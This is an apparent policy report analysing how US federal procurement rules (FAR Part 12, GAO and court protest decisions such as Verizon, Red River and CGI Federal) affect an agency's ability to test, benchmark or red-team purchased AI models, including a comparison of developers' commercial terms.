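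In *Verizon Wireless* (2012), GSA's main evidence was a declaration by its program manager, who had worked in the wireless industry. On sales leakage, he cited states, such as Virginia and Missouri, that GSA described as using mandatory statewide contracts. GAO did not accept this as proof of customary practice. A state that requires its own offices to use one contract does not necessarily require the seller to enforce that rule, and none of his examples concerned a sales leakage clause.

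Verizon won on three other terms as well:

- A price maintenance clause required a carrier to lower its GSA price if it offered another eligible customer a price at least 10% lower for a comparable service, even if the terms of the two deals differed. GSA cited a clause that Verizon had accepted from the Air Force, but that clause compared only customers buying on a similar scale and on the same terms. GAO found the two materially different. Since GSA's one concrete example did not match, GAO would not trust the manager's general statements about other contracts.
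- GSA wanted carriers to let customers switch off international roaming at no extra charge, because phones near the border can connect to foreign towers. The manager named three carriers that could do this. GSA did not show whether they offered it to commercial customers or had merely agreed to it for the government.
- A pooling clause let offices share unused minutes among their staff. GSA argued only that Verizon had protested too late and twice declined to address the merits, so GAO treated the point as conceded.

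Protesters have to be specific too. Verizon also objected to a requirement to report performance measurements, arguing that carriers did not ordinarily track some of them and that the law restricted sharing others. It did not identify the measurements it could not share or the legal restrictions, and GAO rejected that part of the protest. An AI developer protesting a safety-reporting clause would need to name the reports that its commercial customers do not receive, because a general complaint about burden would probably fail.

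### Other government contracts

The Army wanted to pay for rubbish collection at Fort Polk, Louisiana, by the ton. Red River Waste Solutions, which already held the contract, argued that commercial customers with regular collection schedules pay by the month or by the container. A lorry costs about the same to run whether the bins are full or empty, so a contractor paid by the ton can lose money when people throw away less.

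The Army's market research had three parts. First, the Army looked at contracts at three other Army posts. One paid by the month, one ran its own landfill and did not track cost by tonnage, and one paid by the ton. Second, the Army published a notice asking companies to comment on per-ton pricing. Of the seven that replied, four suggested monthly prices and three did not comment on per-ton pricing. Third, the Army relied on a conversation between staff at another post and a sales representative in upstate New York, who said his company priced by the ton.

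In *Red River Waste Solutions, LP* (2016), GAO found the Army's evidence of customary commercial practice insufficient. GAO reasoned that federal contracts are not generally part of the commercial marketplace, because the FAR's definition of a commercial item rests on customary use outside government. If government contracts counted, anything the government buys could become commercial. Most of the companies that replied to the notice had pointed to a different practice, and the silence of the other three was not evidence of the practice the Army claimed. The Army also relied on a sales representative, but it had no contract from his company, no document from him and no account of how he knew the industry.

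GAO had been less categorical in the Verizon case, where it compared the Air Force clause with GSA's in detail. An agency might infer from that comparison that a sufficiently similar government contract would count as evidence of customary practice. Red River makes that hard to argue, although GAO wrote "generally" and referred to the federal government. The decision does not address state contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply to them, since states are governments too.

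Agencies therefore cannot create a custom by repeating a clause in their contracts. If ten agencies obtained testing rights from AI developers, their contracts would still be no evidence of what private customers agree to. A voluntary testing agreement between a developer and a government evaluator would probably not be evidence either, because no private buyer is a party to it.

The Army had also concluded that per-ton pricing was in the government's best interest and would encourage the contractor to keep costs down. Even if true, this has no bearing on whether the term was customary. In Smelkinson, the agency defended its disclosure clause as necessary to prevent overcharging, and GAO declined to consider the point until the agency had sought a waiver. Severe risks likewise give an officer a reason to request a waiver for a safety term, but they do not show that the term is customary.

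### What would count as proof

The decisions describe bad evidence more than good evidence, so the contents of a persuasive file have to be inferred. It would include the text of clauses from contracts between private parties for the same kind of product on a comparable scale, written answers from several suppliers to a question about the exact term, and statements from named people who explain how they know the market. The contracting officer would also need to collect this evidence before issuing the solicitation.

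For AI models, some of this evidence is easy to obtain, because developers post their standard terms and an officer can save copies. It is harder to see the contracts that large companies negotiate privately, which are where an unusual testing right would most likely appear. An officer could ask developers for examples with the customers' names removed, though a developer that dislikes the proposed term has little reason to help. One or two examples might also be too few, since a term that a single bank once negotiated is hardly customary. None of these decisions sets a percentage of the market that must use a term before it counts as customary.

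### When the agency admits that the term is unusual

In the three cases that the suppliers won, GAO recommended that the agency drop the disputed terms, do proper market research or obtain a waiver, which left open the possibility of using the terms later. It also recommended that the agency pay the protester's costs, including legal fees. DLA, which had lost in 1999, later used waivers heavily.

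One of its waivers came before GAO in 2011, when two distributors protested the terms of a contract to supply food in Texas and New Mexico. DLA admitted that several of the terms departed from commercial practice. Its contracting officer had signed a class waiver on 22 October 2010, five days before the solicitation, and the Director of Subsistence Supplier Operations had approved it. For three of the main departures, the waiver and a later addendum set out the customary practice and DLA's reason for not following it:

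| DLA's term | Customary practice | DLA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its own clause on price adjustment | Contracts often let prices change to cope with inflation | No single price index suited the suppliers in a changing market |
| Sellers pass rebates and discounts on to the government | Manufacturers and distributors use rebates, discounts and freight allowances as incentives between themselves | To avoid excessive charges along the supply chain and make prices transparent |
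| The government may change delivery and shipment requirements on its own | Both parties agree to changes | Military customers need food daily and their needs may change |

Besides the waiver, the record before GAO showed that DLA had talked with the industry about its pricing method since 2008 and had letters from a trade association, the International Foodservice Distributors Association. Companies had commented that the pricing structure was inconsistent with commercial practice. Those comments would have hurt DLA in a dispute over whether a term was customary, but here they helped because they showed that the agency knew what the practice was. The contracting officer also described several fraud indictments over food contracts abroad and cited a Defense Department Inspector General report that criticised DLA's oversight of food costs in Afghanistan.

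In *U.S. Foodservice, Inc.; Labatt Food Services, LP* (2011), GAO reviewed the waiver for reasonableness and denied the protests. The distributors argued that DLA could have dealt with fraud in other ways, but GAO called this mere disagreement with the agency's rationale. GAO had accepted a similar waiver in a 2009 protest by PWC Logistics. The government was then investigating whether PWC had overcharged it by hundreds of millions of dollars on food for operations in Iraq, Kuwait and Jordan, according to excerpts on Wifcon's *FAR 12.302*, a page that collects protest decisions.

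A waiver can let an agency use terms that are not customary, as a 2023 dispute shows. DLA was buying building and repair supplies, and in January it amended the solicitation to make sellers pass on any discounts they received for paying their own suppliers promptly. The amendment also barred mark-ups by sellers' affiliates. SupplyCore, a competitor, protested that the terms were not customary. DLA withdrew them, obtained a waiver and put them back. SupplyCore and a second company then protested, and GAO denied both protests in June in *SupplyCore, Inc.; Noble Supply & Logistics, LLC* (2023). The waiver cited two food suppliers that had pleaded guilty in connection with inflated prices or concealed mark-ups. GAO also ruled that DLA did not need further market research, since everyone already agreed that the terms were unusual.

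A safety clause would have been a less familiar subject for a waiver. All three DLA waivers were supported by evidence of actual fraud and protected the government from overpaying, which is an ordinary concern of any buyer. An agency that wanted to test a model for severe risks would have had to explain why those risks mattered to its own purchase, not only to the public.

### Can an agency act before anything has gone wrong?

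The losing food distributors challenged the same solicitation in the Court of Federal Claims. In *U.S. Foodservice, Inc. v. United States*, Miller (2011) also upheld the waiver, for reasons that are useful to anyone who wants a safety term. She rejected one distributor's argument that DLA had to demonstrate a need for its terms and that the existing way of buying already met its needs. An agency has to give a reasoned account of the risk and of its response, but it does not have to prove that the old terms have failed or produce research showing that the new ones will work.

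She relied on two Federal Circuit decisions about changes in how agencies buy. In *CHE Consulting* (2008), a Navy office required a single company to maintain both the hardware and software of an important computer system, because it feared that two companies would blame each other when something broke. The court allowed this without evidence that the office had had such breakdowns in the past. In *Weeks Marine* (2009), the Army Corps of Engineers changed how it awarded dredging contracts. The court accepted the Corps's stated reasons without empirical evidence that the new method would work better.

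Under this approach, an agency would not have to wait for an AI model to cause harm before asking to test it. But the distributors pointed out that if the mere possibility of fraud justifies a waiver, it could justify one in any purchase, leaving the ban on unusual terms with little effect. Miller acknowledged the force of this argument but still thought it reasonable for DLA to try to reduce fraud. She might not accept every risk as grounds for a waiver, however, since DLA could point to earlier fraud in the same industry.

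### A valid waiver does not save an irrational clause

Miller nevertheless stopped the purchase because one clause required each seller to warrant, throughout the contract, that its delivered price to the government was no higher than its delivered price to any commercial customer. Food manufacturers often negotiate special prices directly with large customers, and the distributor, which only delivers the goods, cannot offer those prices to anyone else without the manufacturer's permission. DLA's clause would have required a distributor to match prices it did not set, and a false warranty could have exposed it to prosecution for fraud.

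DLA explained that sellers needed an incentive to negotiate lower prices. Miller found this reason too disconnected from what the clause required and called the clause irrational. She barred DLA from continuing the purchase with the clause in that form. GAO had dismissed objections to the same clause a few months earlier. Miller criticised GAO for seeming to assume that once an agency had good reason to depart from commercial practice, whatever it substituted was reasonable. GAO noted in the Verizon case a year later that even with a valid waiver, an agency needs a reasonable basis for the particular term.

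This is a realistic danger for AI safety clauses when an agency buys through a reseller. A reseller that guaranteed the developer would give testers access to its unreleased models would be promising something only the developer could deliver. The agency would be better off if the clause asked the reseller to get the developer's written agreement before award, or if the agency bought directly from the developer.

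Miller also noted that DLA had received no offer that accepted its terms, although the work was worth about $18 million. She said this was a sign that something was badly wrong, though she did not treat it as proof that the terms were unreasonable. Even if an agency can defend a clause legally, vendors may refuse to sell under it.

Without a valid waiver, a court need not consider the merits of the clause. In *CW Government Travel, Inc. v. United States* (Miller, 2011), the court held that GSA's 15-year fixed pricing schedule for travel services was unlawful because it violated customary commercial practice.

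### Orders under GSA Schedule contracts

Under the Federal Supply Schedules, GSA signs a long-term contract with each seller, and other agencies place orders under it. If the limit on unusual terms applied only to GSA's contract, an agency could add any terms it wanted to its order.

The question reached the Federal Circuit through a dispute over when Medicare contractors could send invoices. Medicare uses contractors to find overpayments to doctors and hospitals, and pays them a percentage of what it recovers. Under the 2008 contracts, a contractor could usually invoice about 41 days after the Medicare agency demanded repayment. In 2014 the agency requested quotations for new orders that made the contractor wait until the doctor or hospital had lost two levels of appeal, typically 120 to 420 days after the demand. CGI Federal, one of the contractors, protested.

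Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Reverses CFC's CGI Federal Decision and Clarifies the Law* reports that both GAO and the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the limit did not govern these orders. In the Verizon case, GAO had applied it to a broader purchasing arrangement under the Schedules. Neither side disputed on appeal that the services were commercial and that the payment terms were not customary, so the only remaining question was whether the limit applied.

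In *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States* (Moore, 2015), the Federal Circuit held that the limit in the codified FAR 12.302(c) applies to Schedule orders. That provision covers any "solicitation or contract" for commercial items, and the FAR defines a solicitation to include a request for quotations and a contract to include an order. The part of the FAR on Schedules did not mention the limit, but Part 12 takes precedence over inconsistent parts. The court reversed the decision and sent the case back, without needing to decide CGI's other argument, that the payment terms violated the 1994 Act.

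Under the codified rule and CGI Federal, an agency buying AI through a Schedule contract needed a waiver to put an unusual testing obligation in the order, even if it left the contract itself unchanged.

### Who may protest, and by when

Only an "interested party" may protest. The Federal Circuit takes its definition from the statute on GAO protests, which covers actual or prospective bidders whose direct economic interest would be affected by the award or the failure to award. Researchers, advocacy groups and members of the public do not qualify. It is also hard to use a protest to get a safety term into a contract, because the limit in 12.302 restricts what agencies add and does not require them to add anything.

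A developer that sells only through a reseller may not qualify either, because the reseller makes the offer and the developer is its supplier. If the reseller is content with a testing clause, perhaps because it expects the developer to bear the burden, the company with the strongest objection might have no right to protest. The developer could still refuse to supply the reseller on those terms.

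A company can sometimes protest without submitting an offer. CGI did not bid on the 2014 orders because it objected to the payment terms. It protested to GAO before bidding closed, lost, and went to court within three business days. The government argued that CGI had lost its status as a prospective bidder when bidding closed during the GAO protest. Moore rejected this argument because CGI had pursued its rights without a break. She contrasted CGI with a company in an earlier case that let nearly three months pass after losing its first protest and went to court only after another firm had won the contract.

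Under GAO's rules, a supplier must challenge an obvious defect in a solicitation before initial proposals are due or, if the agency adds the defect later, before the next deadline for proposals. In SupplyCore, DLA argued that the complaint about prompt-payment discounts came too late because the original solicitation had required sellers to pass on "all discounts". GAO found that sellers could reasonably have read the original wording differently, and it resolves doubts about timing in the protester's favour.

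The Verizon protests were also on time because GSA had invited carriers to take exception to any term, and told Verizon only after receiving its quotation that some terms were mandatory. Verizon then protested before the next deadline in each case. A solicitation that invited AI developers to propose changes to a safety clause would similarly let them protest later if the agency refused to change it.

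Competitors can also object to concessions. The decisions collected by Wifcon include a 2011 protest by Diebold against the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator that had agreed to reduce the liability of the winning company, ADT, in the final contract without offering other bidders the same terms. GAO ruled that the regulator should have amended the solicitation. An agency that published a strict testing clause and then relaxed it for its preferred developer would have the same problem.

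### What happens to a term that nobody protests?

If no eligible supplier protests a non-customary term in time, the agency can award the contract with the term in it, and the seller that signs has agreed to perform it. In *Blue & Gold Fleet* (2007), the Federal Circuit held that a bidder cannot wait to see whether it wins and then complain about a defect it could have seen from the start. Miller applied that rule in the food case and found that the distributors had met it by suing before award.

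A seller might still dispute the term when the agency tries to enforce it. The seller would then have to argue that it is not bound by a promise it accepted without protest, which looks like a weaker position than protesting before award.

Many unusual terms have probably survived because no one protested them. A protest costs money and annoys a customer, so a company has little reason to file one if it expects to comply easily or thinks the agency will never use the term. DLA's disclosure clause had appeared in other solicitations before Smelkinson challenged it. A modest AI safety clause might have gone unchallenged even under the codified rule if the leading developers already did what it required.

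An agency could not safely assume that no seller will protest, and one protest is enough to put the clause in dispute. When the market has only a few sellers and each wants to keep precedents out of its contracts, one of them is fairly likely to object. The contracting officer cannot know before the deadline whether any of them will.

### How much of this survives the overhaul?

The SupplyCore decision came two years before the FAR Council issued the overhaul text, and all these rulings apply the old codified rule. Each ruling's effect now depends on which part of that rule it interpreted.

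The rules for proving customary commercial practice still matter wherever the overhaul text refers to that practice, as it does for tailoring 52.212-4. If a contracting officer rewrote the inspection paragraph to permit safety testing, a protester could cite Smelkinson, Verizon and Red River and ask for private contracts that contain a right to such testing.

The same rules could work against a developer that asks an officer to drop an agency's own clause as inconsistent with customary practice. The developer's unsupported statement that no one else asks for the clause should carry no more weight than the sales representative's word did in Red River. It is less clear who would complain, though a rival that had accepted the clause might have a reason to, particularly if complying with it was expensive.

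Under the overhaul text, the central question about an added clause is now whether a deviation or a supplement authorises it, and evidence about private contracts does not answer that. In Verizon, GSA had obtained a deviation from its own regulations for the price maintenance clause, but it did not claim that this counted as a waiver under 12.302(c). It lost because it had not proved that the clause was customary. Under the overhaul text, a properly approved deviation might have been enough to include the clause.

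A protester could still rely on the 1994 Act. The court in CGI Federal left that argument undecided. If GAO or a court considered it, the old decisions on evidence would be the obvious starting point, because GAO treated the FAR's limit on unusual terms as implementing the Act.

The CGI Federal ruling on Schedule orders probably also applies to the new bar on added clauses. The new bar, like the old one, covers solicitations and contracts, so the argument from the FAR's definitions still holds as long as those definitions include quotations and orders. An agency would then need a deviation or a supplement to add a free-standing safety clause to a Schedule order, where it once needed a waiver.

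The overhaul has the least effect on the review of an agency's reasons. Miller's standard came from the general law on arbitrary government action, not from 12.302(c), so a seller could challenge a safety clause as irrational even if the clause had a valid deviation. The agency would need to explain the risk and connect it to the clause's requirements. The rules on who may protest and when also come from outside Part 12, so a developer that objected to the clause would still have to act before proposals were due.

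## What testing can the government do under the standard terms?

An agency that buys an AI model on ordinary Part 12 terms can already do some testing without adding a clause. How much it can do depends on the kind of testing:

- Pre-award evaluation compares competing products before the agency chooses one.
- Acceptance testing checks whether what the seller delivers meets the contract.
- Continued testing is whatever the agency does with its own accounts after award, as a user.
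- Special access covers things that ordinary customers cannot reach, such as unreleased models, versions with the safeguards removed, a model's internals (above all its weights, the numbers it learns in training) and the records of the developer's own tests.

The standard terms support pre-award evaluation and acceptance testing fairly well. Continued testing depends mostly on the seller's licence. The standard terms do not provide special access, so a testing-access clause would have to supply it.

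### Pre-award evaluation

Agencies use a solicitation provision, FAR 52.212-2, to announce how they will judge offers. The November 2025 version, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), has a blank where the contracting officer lists the evaluation factors in order of importance. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, officers generally must use this provision in purchases above $9 million and may use it in smaller ones.

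Contracting officers have more freedom to tailor the evaluation provision, 52.212-2, than the general terms of purchase, 52.212-4. They may tailor 52.212-4 only to reflect customary commercial practice, but 52.212-2 "should be tailored for the acquisition", with no condition about the market. An officer can therefore make resistance to misuse an evaluation factor without a deviation and without asking whether private buyers care about it.

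The agency can then test the competing models itself. Under the codified subpart, *Streamlined Procedures for Evaluation and Solicitation for Commercial Products*, a technical evaluation normally examines product literature, technical features, warranty terms and, if the agency asks for them, product samples. For a hosted model, a sample would be a trial account. The agency could put the same few hundred requests to each model and compare the answers. For purchases up to $9 million, which would include most orders for a few thousand chatbot accounts, the overhaul text does not require an evaluation plan or scores.

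In section 3307 of the U.S. Code, Congress also directed that the FAR let agency heads, "under appropriate conditions", require sellers to demonstrate that their items meet the specification. Agency heads may also require proof that the items have won acceptance in the commercial market or have satisfied an agency under a recent contract. The proof requirement could count against a developer that offers a specially hardened version of its model, because no one may have bought that version before.

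During market research, before there is a solicitation, agencies should not ask potential sellers for more than the minimum information they need, so a long safety questionnaire is inappropriate at that stage. Once offers arrive, the agency has to judge them by the criteria it announced. The overhaul text ties the technical factor to how well the product meets the government's requirement, so an agency risks a protest if it marks a model down on a biological-weapons test when its solicitation mentioned only office work.

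The bigger weakness is that the results go out of date. Pre-award evaluation shows how a model behaved on the day of the test, and a developer can change a hosted model before the agency starts using it. If the winning model refused 97% of the harmful requests in the evaluation, the contractor does not have to maintain that rate unless the officer writes a figure into the schedule of supplies and services.

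### Acceptance testing

Under the inspection paragraph of 52.212-4 (formerly (a) in the codified clause, now (b) in the overhaul version), the government "reserves the right to inspect or test any supplies or services" that the seller has "tendered for acceptance". A seller tenders something by presenting it as the finished performance the contract calls for. For a hosted model, that is the service the agency's staff can log in to. The right therefore does not cover a model still in training, a model the developer has not released, or the developer's offices. It covers a version without safety filters only if the agency bought that version.

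Most of the paragraph's remedies apply to "nonconforming" supplies or services, meaning those that do not meet the contract's requirements. An agency may run any test it likes on what the seller tenders, but it can act on the result only if the product fails to meet a requirement. If the contract describes the model as "a general-purpose assistant", a poor score on a malware test will probably not make it nonconforming.

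The *Special Requirements for the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, from the Defense Logistics Agency's supplement, confirms this narrow reading. If a contract uses 52.212-4 without an addendum, the government has only the inspection rights that the paragraph expressly states.

Under the codified *12.402 Acceptance*, the paragraph assumes that the government will rely on the seller's assurances, and it is generally appropriate for "noncomplex" items. If an item was complex, or the agency would use it in a critical application, the section directed the officer to put other inspection procedures in an addendum where they were more appropriate. A frontier AI model is plainly complex, so an officer buying one could cite this section to justify other procedures, but still needed a waiver if they were inconsistent with customary practice. Part 12 of the overhaul text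 has no equivalent section.

Alternate I of the overhaul version of the clause gives the government a much wider testing right in contracts that pay by the hour. As reprinted by the Department of Energy, it lets the government inspect and test materials and services "at all places and times before acceptance". If the government tests at the premises of the seller or a subcontractor, the seller must arrange reasonable facilities and help.

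An agency cannot choose Alternate I just to gain this right. Part 12 allows hourly contracts only for commercial services that companies commonly sell by the hour, and only if the purchase is competitive and the officer finds a fixed price unsuitable. An agency that pays a developer's engineers by the hour to adapt a model might qualify, and could then test the adaptation during the work. The right covers only materials and services under that contract, so it would not extend to how the developer trained the original model. An ordinary subscription would not qualify. Paying by usage probably would not help, since the FAR Council has proposed letting agencies buy metered services such as cloud computing at a firm fixed price, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

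### Testing before the seller delivers

Safety researchers often want to test a model before its release, when the developer can still fix what they find. In procurement, this is testing before tender, which the FAR has long discouraged for commercial purchases. The codified rule is *12.208 Contract quality assurance*, which 12.105(a) replaced in the overhaul text.

| | Codified 12.208 | Overhaul 12.105(a) |
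|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | Contracts must rely on the seller's existing quality system as a substitute for government testing before tender | Agencies must let the seller use its existing quality system to inspect or test before delivery, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Exception | In-process inspection, if customary market practice includes it | None stated |
| How the government inspects in process | Consistently with commercial practice | Not addressed |
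| Commercial services | The government must rely on the seller for all testing needed before tender | Same rule |

In-process inspection means checking an item while the seller is still making it. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be testing a version saved partway through training or a candidate for release.

Under 12.208, the government could inspect a product in process if private buyers of similar products did so. Otherwise, the contracting officer needed a waiver. The Defense Logistics Agency's supplement treats in-process inspection as customary if market research shows that the industry uses it "at least sometimes" for the same or similar items. Two parts of the codified text differ on how common the practice must be. The exception in 12.208 applies if market practices "include" in-process inspection, while *46.102 Policy*, in the FAR's part on quality assurance, requires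 only that they "permit" it. A developer that let customers test early on request, but rarely received such requests, would meet the second wording more easily than the first.

The overhaul dropped the market exception, so an agency can no longer cite it to test a commercial product before delivery. But the overhaul also weakened the rule that the exception applied to. An officer who wants to test before delivery could argue that relying on the developer alone is not practicable for that purchase. The officer could also argue that, now that the words "as a substitute" are gone, 12.105(a) only lets the seller use its own quality system and does not stop the government from testing too.

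A developer would reply that those words are still in the 1994 Act. Section 3307 requires the FAR to let sellers of commercial products, as far as practicable, substitute their own systems for government testing before tender. But the Act refers to testing that the government would otherwise be required to do, and a test that an agency chooses to do is arguably different. Neither argument gives the agency a right to test before tender, and at most each removes an obstacle to negotiating one.

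The rule for services is stricter than the one for products, and the overhaul kept it. Before the seller presents a service, officers must rely on the seller for all the testing needed to ensure that it conforms to the contract. Neither the old nor the new version allows an exception for market practice or practicability. A developer of a hosted model therefore has a reason to describe it as a service, while an agency that wants to test it early would do better to classify it as software.

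### Continued testing

After acceptance, an agency can learn a good deal about a model by using it. It has a reason to keep checking, because the inspection paragraph lets the government demand repair, replacement or reperformance when it finds a defect after acceptance. The government must act within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the defect, and before any substantial change in the item's condition not caused by the defect.

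The seller's licence determines what the agency may do with its accounts. In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the model misbehave. If the developer's usage policy forbids attempts to get around the model's safeguards, such an exercise would breach the contract even if a government employee ran it.

The overhaul version of 52.212-4 still ranks an attached licence above the inspection paragraph, so the safest place for permission to test is the schedule. A separate clause would also work if the officer had authority to add it, because the new order of precedence ranks other clauses in the contract above addenda. Because the new order no longer lists software licences by name, the agency could argue that terms that are only on the developer's website and not attached to the contract are "other documents", which rank below the inspection paragraph.

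An officer who wants to negotiate the licence can cite *46.102 Policy*, which requires agencies to ensure that no contract prevents the government from performing inspection. A developer might answer that its licence lets the agency check whether the model does what the contract promises, and forbids only attacks on it. That distinction is reasonable for a word processor, but less convincing for a model that the contract promises will resist misuse, because attacking the model is the obvious way to check.

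### Special access and the software rule

The inspection paragraph covers only what the seller tenders, so it excludes unreleased models and, usually, versions with the safeguards removed. The FAR's rule on commercial software also limits the government's access to model internals and test records.

The codified rule, *12.212 Computer software*, and its replacement, 12.107, are nearly identical. Under both, sellers generally do not have to supply technical information that the public does not customarily get, and do not have to give the government rights to use, modify, copy or disclose the software unless both sides agree. A developer that keeps its weights secret could rely on either protection to refuse access to them.

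The test records an agency can require depend on what the developer publishes. If the developer customarily publishes a report on its safety tests with each new model, an agency can require a copy without conflicting with the rule. The agency generally cannot require the underlying logs, the results of tests left out of the report, or a list of known weaknesses.

It is less clear whether an agency can demand material that a developer shows to large business customers in confidence. Read literally, such material is not provided to "the public", so an agency could not demand it even though private buyers receive it. But the same sentence of the rule refers to licences "customarily provided to the public", and the FAR often uses "the public" to mean buyers outside government. On that reading, the agency could ask for whatever an ordinary business customer gets. The second reading seems better,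 because Part 12 otherwise compares the government with private buyers, not with people who have bought nothing.

The rule also covers offerors, so it affects pre-award evaluation. An agency generally should not require developers to provide unpublished test records in order to compete. It could probably give credit to developers that volunteer them, since a developer that declines could still win on price or performance. If the credit were so large that no one could win without it, a protester could fairly call it a requirement.

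The word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions, but neither version of the rule describes when one applies. The defence supplement's version, *227.7202-1 Policy*, omits the word and bars the demand, with a specific exception for documentation of modifications. The FAR Council proposed a similar exception for all agencies in September 2026. The proposed rules would bring civilian data rights closer to defence practice in other respects too, as Wiley notes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

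Treating the test records as technical data instead of information about software would not help an agency either, because under 12.106 the government acquires only the technical data that sellers customarily provide to the public with a commercial product.

One paragraph of 52.212-4 does give government auditors access to a seller's records. In most negotiated purchases above the simplified acquisition threshold, a dollar limit below which lighter rules apply, the Comptroller General may examine records "directly pertinent" to transactions under the contract until three years after final payment. The paragraph does not give this right to the agency that bought the model. The right covers data in any form, so it might include the results of a test that the contract required, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the developer's general research on dangerous capabilities. It also does not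 require the developer to create records that it would not otherwise keep.

### An example: a hosted model that changes every month

Suppose an agency buys 400 accounts on a hosted model directly from the developer, for twelve months at a fixed monthly price. The schedule requires the model to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests in an agreed test throughout the contract, and lets the agency run that test from its own accounts. The developer updates the model each month.

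When an update arrives, the agency can run the test on the version its staff are now using. If a model's true refusal rate is 95%, its score on 1,000 requests would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points by chance. A score of 94% could easily be due to chance, but 88% would be a real failure. The agency cannot insist on testing the update before it goes live, testing the model with its filters off, or reading the developer's own comparison of the two versions.

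The developer might object that the agency accepted the service in the first month and that an update is not a new tender. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how the officer set up the purchase. If each month is a separate line item, with its own invoice and acceptance, the agency has a good argument that the developer tenders the service again every month. If the agency paid for the year in advance and accepted the service once, it would have to rely on its rights after acceptance. The simplest solution is to state in the schedule that each update is subject to acceptance.

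Suppose the June update scores 88%. The agency can refuse to accept June's service, and the government pays only for what it accepts. It can also require the developer to perform the service again at no extra cost, which here would mean fixing the model or restoring the May version. A developer that serves millions of customers from one model may be unwilling to do either for 400 accounts. If reperformance is not possible or will not correct the defect, the agency can seek an equitable price reduction. The clause has no formula for the reduction, so the two sides would have to agree on how much less a model is worth when it refuses 88% of harmful requests instead of 95%. If they cannot agree, the Disputes paragraph applies.

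The agency can also end the contract for cause. Under 12.304 of the overhaul text, it must first send a cure notice warning the developer of the failure. If the developer does not fix the failure, the contracting officer sends a written termination notice with the reasons, the remedies the government will seek or a date for announcing them, and notice of the right to appeal. If the termination is found to be improper, it counts as a termination for the government's convenience.

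Monthly updates make the time limits tight. When the July update replaces the June version, the developer can argue that the item's condition has substantially changed and that the agency has lost its rights over June's defect. The agency should therefore test within days of each update, save the model's answers and send its complaint before the next update. An agency that first tests in November will have little to claim for defects from the summer.

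The licence can also reduce these remedies. If the contract attaches the developer's terms as an addendum, and those terms offer the service "as is" or make service credits the customer's only remedy, they outrank both the inspection paragraph and the warranty of fitness. GSA's version of the clause ranks the licence below every paragraph, so the agency would keep the standard remedies, but the limitation of liability would still apply. If the agency had accepted the 88% model and it helped someone on the staff to write malware, the agency would probably pay for the clean-up.

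If the schedule contained no refusal rate, the agency could still run the test every month, provided the licence allowed it. But a poor result would not be a nonconformity, and the fitness warranty would help only if the contract described a purpose for which refusing such requests mattered. The agency could still stop using the model, end the contract for convenience or decline to renew it.

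## Would a testing-access clause match commercial practice?

A developer's licence limits the testing an agency may do and is also the best public evidence of what private customers accept. To show that testing access is customary, an agency would have to start with the leading developers' terms for business customers.

Federal buyers often get these terms through Carahsoft, a reseller with a GSA Schedule contract. On 30 April 2026, GSA approved the agreement that OpenAI offers them through Carahsoft. Much of it repeats the online agreement that OpenAI offered to businesses generally in May 2025. The shared terms are good evidence of private practice, but the changes for federal buyers are not, because GAO does not generally treat federal contracts as part of the commercial marketplace. Carahsoft also carries the July 2025 version of a Google public-sector cloud agreement. Businesses that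 buy directly from Anthropic accept its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and this report uses the version in effect on 23 November 2026.

| Subject | OpenAI, federal buyers | Anthropic, all businesses | Google, public-sector cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | No bypassing of safety mitigations, no model extraction | No reverse engineering; a separate usage policy applies | No reverse engineering; a separate acceptable use policy applies |
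| Benchmarking | No term in the agreement | No term in the main terms | Left to separate service terms |
| Publishing results | Left to a separate policy on sharing and publication | No term in the main terms | Left to separate service terms |
| Audits by the customer | Data protection only, at most once a year | No term in the main terms; a data processing addendum applies | Left to a data processing addendum |
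| Notice of changes | If an update materially reduces functionality | No term in the main terms | 12 months before ending a service or making an interface change that breaks customers' software |

### Red-teaming

OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations for the Services". The same words appear in the 2025 agreement for private businesses, so the ban is an ordinary commercial term. A red team that uses prompts to try to get past the model's refusals would almost certainly breach the ban. OpenAI also bans reverse engineering, which it defines to include attempts to extract or steal the model.

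Anthropic's main terms are less explicit. They do not mention safeguards, though they bar customers from reverse engineering or duplicating the service and from using it to build a competing one. Customers must also follow a separate usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking that policy or attacking the service. The only right to safety information in the terms belongs to Anthropic. Customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about how they use the service.

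Google's consumer terms may show how developers treat exceptions. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses terms of service, Google's general terms ban jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and adversarial prompting, except in authorised safety and bug-testing programmes. If that reading is right, Google lets outsiders attack its models only if it has admitted them to a programme. This is weak evidence of what business customers get, because an agency would sign a separate cloud agreement.

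An agency that broke OpenAI's ban would risk a damages claim as well as the loss of its accounts. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but a customer that breaches the restrictions loses that protection. OpenAI could therefore bring such a claim if an agency's testers found a way around the safeguards, the method leaked, and OpenAI lost business. The agency's liability would normally be capped at what it had paid over the previous year. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, however, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate bypass qualifies. Federal law may limit such a claim, but few contracting officers would want to rely on that.

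An agency could ask for the freedom to test its own application without asking the developer for anything unusual. Many companies build applications on a developer's model, such as a chatbot for bank customers, and presumably try to trick the application before launching it. A bank can attack its own filters without bypassing OpenAI's.

### Benchmarks and publication

Ordinary performance testing fits the terms much better. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output for Customer's use case", and Anthropic also leaves customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose. Customers can hardly make these judgments without testing. OpenAI's customers also own the outputs and may use them to train a model that sorts or classifies data, provided they do not distribute that model. An evaluator could therefore train a private classifier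 to count how often OpenAI's model refuses requests.

Safety benchmarks fall between this kind of testing and red-teaming. An agency that sends a model 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests and counts the refusals has not bypassed anything. But the requests themselves might breach a usage policy, and the developer might mistake them for real misuse. OpenAI may suspend service if a customer's use could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. Customers who use the programming interface in its government-authorised cloud environment must also monitor for abuse and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe cases. An agency would be wise to warn OpenAI before running such a test.

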